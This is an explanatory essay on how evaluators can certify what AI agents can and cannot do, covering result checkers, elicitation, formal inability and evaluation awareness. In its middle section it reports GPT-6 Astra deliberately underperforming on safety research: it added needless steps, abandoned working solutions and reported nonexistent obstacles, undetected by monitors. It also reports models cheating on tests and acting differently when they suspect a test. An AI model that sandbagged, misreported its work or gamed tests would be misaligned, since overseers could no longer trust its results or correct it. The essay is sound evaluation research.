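When a task has no fixed standard of success, a grader has to compare the agent's judgment with someone else's. The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues at METR included such tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

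METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that no design was useful, unless a design can reach the bar without being useful. An evaluator who certified that "the agent can design evaluations" would have to say whether they meant that its designs reach the bar or that they are useful.

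Pass-or-fail scores can also hide progress on such tasks. The post *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* considers a researcher who asks each new model to propose an experiment and finds every proposal unusable without major changes. The researcher may conclude that nothing is improving, even if each proposal is closer to acceptable than the last. A graded scale would show the improvement, but its grades depend on judgment too, so evaluators would need several judges and a measure of how often they agree.

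### Checking the product instead of the agent

Someone who wants one correct result may not need to certify the agent at all, because they can check the result. The computer scientists Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan developed this idea in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (1989). Their checker is a program that examines another program's answer to one particular question. It can ask the other program further questions and toss coins. For any number $k$ that the user chooses, it has to meet two conditions:

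- If the program is right on every input, the checker accepts its answer with probability at least $1-2^{-k}$.
- If the program's answer to this question is wrong, the checker rejects it with probability at least $1-2^{-k}$.

If the program is right about this question but wrong about others, the checker may accept or reject.

One example is a program that decides whether two networks of points and lines are the same, meaning that relabeling the points of one turns it into the other. Suppose the program answers "different" for networks A and B. The checker secretly tosses a coin to pick one of them, relabels its points at random, and asks the program whether the result is the same as A. If A and B are different, a correct program will answer "same" whenever the checker picked A and "different" whenever it picked B. But if they are the same, the relabeled network doesn't reveal which one was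 picked, so the program has only an even chance of giving the expected answer. The chance that a wrong answer passes 20 rounds is less than one in a million. If the program answers "same", the checker uses further questions to work out a relabeling, then tests it directly.

This probability comes from the checker's own random choices and doesn't depend on a task distribution, so it holds for unusual pairs of networks as well as typical ones, however unreliable the program is. Blum and Kannan also require the checker to use much less computing time than solving the problem would take, not counting the program's own running time. Otherwise the checker could solve the problem again, perhaps making the same mistake.

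The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, is a recent example of a checked result. In November 2026, Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the hypothesis in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The original proof was 17.4 million lines long, too long for anyone to verify by reading. According to thezvi, in *AI #196*, Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines. Because Lean rejects any step that does not follow, nobody had to know how often Claude makes mistakes in proofs. People only had to make sure that the formal statement was the Riemann hypothesis, that the proof added no assumptions of its own, and that the checking software was sound.

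This kind of check needs an exact standard and a result that is easier to verify than to produce. For example, anyone can confirm the factors of a large number by multiplying them. It is easy to check that a route is shorter than 100 kilometers, but much harder to check that it is the shortest. Tests only partly check a program repair, since the repaired program can pass them and still fail on other inputs. An agent could supply a proof that its repair is correct, but only if someone has specified exactly what the program should do, and most programs have no such specification.

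There is no such check for a research idea or an evaluation design. A check also comes too late if the agent has already sent the payment or deleted the database, and a task that never ends has no finished product to check.

Even a perfect check of an agent's results doesn't show in advance that the agent will succeed. Lean could verify a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but it can't establish that Claude will prove the next conjecture it is given. The check guarantees safety, because nobody accepts a wrong result, but it doesn't guarantee liveness, which requires the agent to eventually produce a right one. A user with a deadline needs evidence about the agent to judge whether it will do so in time.

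A check that recognizes correct solutions makes unreliable agents much more useful. If an agent solves a problem in only 1% of its runs and the runs are independent, at least one of 300 runs will succeed about 95% of the time, and the check will identify it. An evaluator who saw the agent fail ten times in a row would probably conclude that it could not solve the problem.

### Failing for want of a better test

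Elicitation is the prompting, tools, training and budget that evaluators use to try to bring out an agent's best performance. Poor elicitation can make an agent look much weaker than it is. In an April 2026 experiment, METR gave four models a little extra training in following instructions about how to write out their reasoning. On tasks unlike those in the training, the average rate at which the models followed such instructions rose from 2.9% to 8.8%. Testing only the original models would have understated the rate they could reach with a little training by about two-thirds.

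More elaborate software around a model does not always help. According to a comment on *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, METR tried Codex and Claude Code in place of its own software and found no significant difference. This is mildly reassuring about METR's time horizons, but it shows only that these two alternatives were no better.

Larger budgets help some models and not others. METR let six models spend up to $10,000 per run on speeding up the training of a small language model. Volunteers had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both released in 2025, seemed to make progress, but careful verification showed that their gains were random noise. The newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. METR estimates, very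 roughly, that people spend $2,500 on each further 1% improvement. An evaluator with a small budget might therefore have found no difference between the older and newer models.

An agent may also fail because it does not properly try. OpenAI's researchers noticed that when GPT-6 Astra worked on safety research, it added unnecessary preliminary steps, abandoned working solutions, and reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused. They then gave it matched coding tasks. As thezvi recounts in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, it met about 10% of the hidden grading criteria when the task was described as safety research and about 16% when it was described as capabilities research. Telling it to be careful widened this gap by half.

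One of the researchers said that they had no evidence of a strategy. He suggested a simpler explanation, that the model treats such tasks as suspect but avoids refusing openly. In either case, Astra would be more capable than its score on the safety tasks suggests under a conditional account of capability, which is based on how often the agent succeeds when it tries.

It is hard to know when an agent is not trying. In 2025, METR had another AI system review GPT-5's written reasoning. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) explains that this review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and also uncovered many cases of cheating. The same method would have worked less well on Astra. In most of the sessions where OpenAI's researchers noticed Astra underperforming, its written reasoning contained no obvious decision to do so, and OpenAI's monitoring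 software did not flag the behavior as misalignment.

### Why "it cannot" is hard to certify

To show that an agent can do a task, an evaluator needs only one way of eliciting a success. To show that it cannot, they have to rule out every way. Write $D_e(t,n)$ for "with elicitation $e$, the agent finishes task $t$ within $n$ steps". The two claims are then

$$\text{can: }\exists e\,\exists n\;D_e(t,n)\qquad\qquad\text{cannot: }\forall e\,\forall n\;\neg D_e(t,n)$$

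The second claim has the same form as the claim that an agent meets the deadline on every task, so no finite record can verify it. However many attempts have failed, another prompt or a larger budget might work.

Limiting the budget and the length of the prompt makes the list of possibilities finite, but if a model distinguishes 100,000 different tokens, there are still $10^{100}$ prompts of just 20 tokens. If 299 randomly chosen prompts all fail, the evaluator can be 95% confident that at most 1% of such prompts would work. But random sampling doesn't solve the problem, because users look for a prompt that works rather than choosing one at random, and they can share it once they have found it.

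If "every way of eliciting the ability" includes unlimited further training, hardly any claim of inability will be true, since people could train a model for that very task. A useful certificate therefore has to specify how much effort it covers, for example that three experts spent two weeks and $50,000 without getting the agent to do the task. Predicting whether a larger team with more money would also fail again requires extrapolation.

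The logician Shanxia Wang, who is not the Wang of the logic of knowing how, has given a formal account of inability. Wang (2026), in *A Logic of Inability*, considers a group of agents who each choose one action at the same time. A coalition $C$ is some part of this group. It is unable to ensure an outcome $\varphi$ if, whatever its members do, the others could act so that $\varphi$ does not come about:

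$$\forall\sigma_C\;\exists\sigma_{\overline C}\;:\;\text{the result does not satisfy }\varphi$$

Here $\sigma_C$ is the coalition's choice of actions and $\sigma_{\overline C}$ is everyone else's.

Inability here means being unable to ensure an outcome, which is weaker than what "cannot" usually means in a safety evaluation. Suppose two players each put down a coin, and the first wants the coins to match. The first player is unable to ensure a match, because the second could always choose the other side, but the coins may still match half the time. Wang therefore warns that a system's inability to ensure harm is not a complete guarantee of safety.

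The inability of the whole group is a stronger notion, meaning that no combination of its members' actions leads to the outcome. If the group is the agent, the person who prompts it and whoever supplies its tools, this is close to claiming that no elicitation will work.

Two of Wang's theorems fit evaluators' practice well. The first is that if a coalition cannot ensure an outcome, no smaller coalition within it can either. The converse is false, since an agent that fails alone may succeed with an expert's help, so an evaluator who wants to rule out an ability should test the agent with the best help available. The second theorem is that a coalition that cannot ensure a weaker goal cannot ensure a stronger one that includes it. UK AISI's tests of the component tasks of self-replication rely on this logic, which holds as long as every route to self-replication requires the component.

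Wang's logic covers only single choices. It leaves out limited resources, ignorance of one's own abilities, and learning, which are the main reasons an agent might fail a test today and pass it next month.

Inability is easier to certify when the agent's environment blocks the action. An evaluator can establish that an agent can't send email from a particular computer by verifying that the computer has no connection to any network. This certifies a limit on what the agent can do on that computer, whatever its general ability, and the certificate is valid only while the computer stays disconnected.

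### Agents that suspect a test

A statistical certificate assumes that the test runs come from the same population as the real ones. Drawing the tasks at random from real work does not ensure this if the agent can tell it is being tested and acts differently as a result.

Recent models often write in their reasoning that they are being tested. In a study published in November 2026, OpenAI's Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models behaved in a safety test, which measured whether they respect warnings, and in similar situations from real use of Codex. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the models mentioned being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, depending on the model, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

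In its November 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic looks at the model's internal activity instead of what it writes. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that a judge scored each audit transcript from 1 to 10 for signs that the model internally treated the situation as a test. Scores of 6 or more mean that this belief was connected to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema reasonably objects that Anthropic says little about how the belief changed those choices, so readers don't know whether to adjust the results up or down.

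Test results may need adjusting up or down. When peralice added a line to one honeypot saying it was part of a benchmark of agent behavior, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The same line made little difference for Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). But in the OpenAI study, all six models did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

The test seems to have misjudged the models' success rates because the models guessed what it was for, and often guessed wrong. They succeeded in 61.3% of runs where they correctly inferred that it was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% of runs where they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the text. Infobae adds that the test cases only approximately matched real ones. Still, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* points out that models that did better in the test also tended to do better in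 real use. The test therefore remained useful for comparing models.

A simple model shows how large the error can be. Suppose that an agent succeeds with probability $p_1$ when it suspects a test and $p_0$ when it does not, and that it suspects one in a share $s_T$ of test runs and $s_R$ of real runs. If the tasks are otherwise alike, the test score differs from the real success rate by

$$(s_T-s_R)(p_1-p_0)$$

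With $s_T=70\%$, $s_R=10\%$, $p_1=95\%$ and $p_0=85\%$, the agent scores 92% on the test but succeeds in only 86% of real runs. More test tasks will not reduce this difference, and the confidence interval does not account for it.

An evaluator could try to count only the tasks in which the agent did not suspect a test. If the agent passed 299 tasks but suspected a test in 209 of them, the other 90 would support a failure rate of at most 3.3% instead of 1%. But those 90 tasks may be unusual in other ways, and an agent can suspect a test without mentioning it.

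An agent's suspicion that it is being tested weakens claims about how reliably it will do a task in use, and claims that it cannot do the task. It does less to weaken a claim that the agent can do the task at all, because an agent that really completes a difficult repair has shown that it can, whatever it believed at the time.

Making tests more realistic helps for a while. OpenAI warns that models may easily recognize an environment as artificial even if it seemed realistic to the previous generation, so a test suite that worked last year may need replacing. METR reports that recent models are increasingly able to distinguish alignment tests from capability tests, often because something in the environment looks fake.

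The most direct remedy is to score real work, as OpenAI did with its internal research tasks. Even if the agent suspects it is being tested, it can't behave differently in the test than in use, because they are the same runs. But someone has to judge each result without a prepared answer, and the agent's failures have real consequences.
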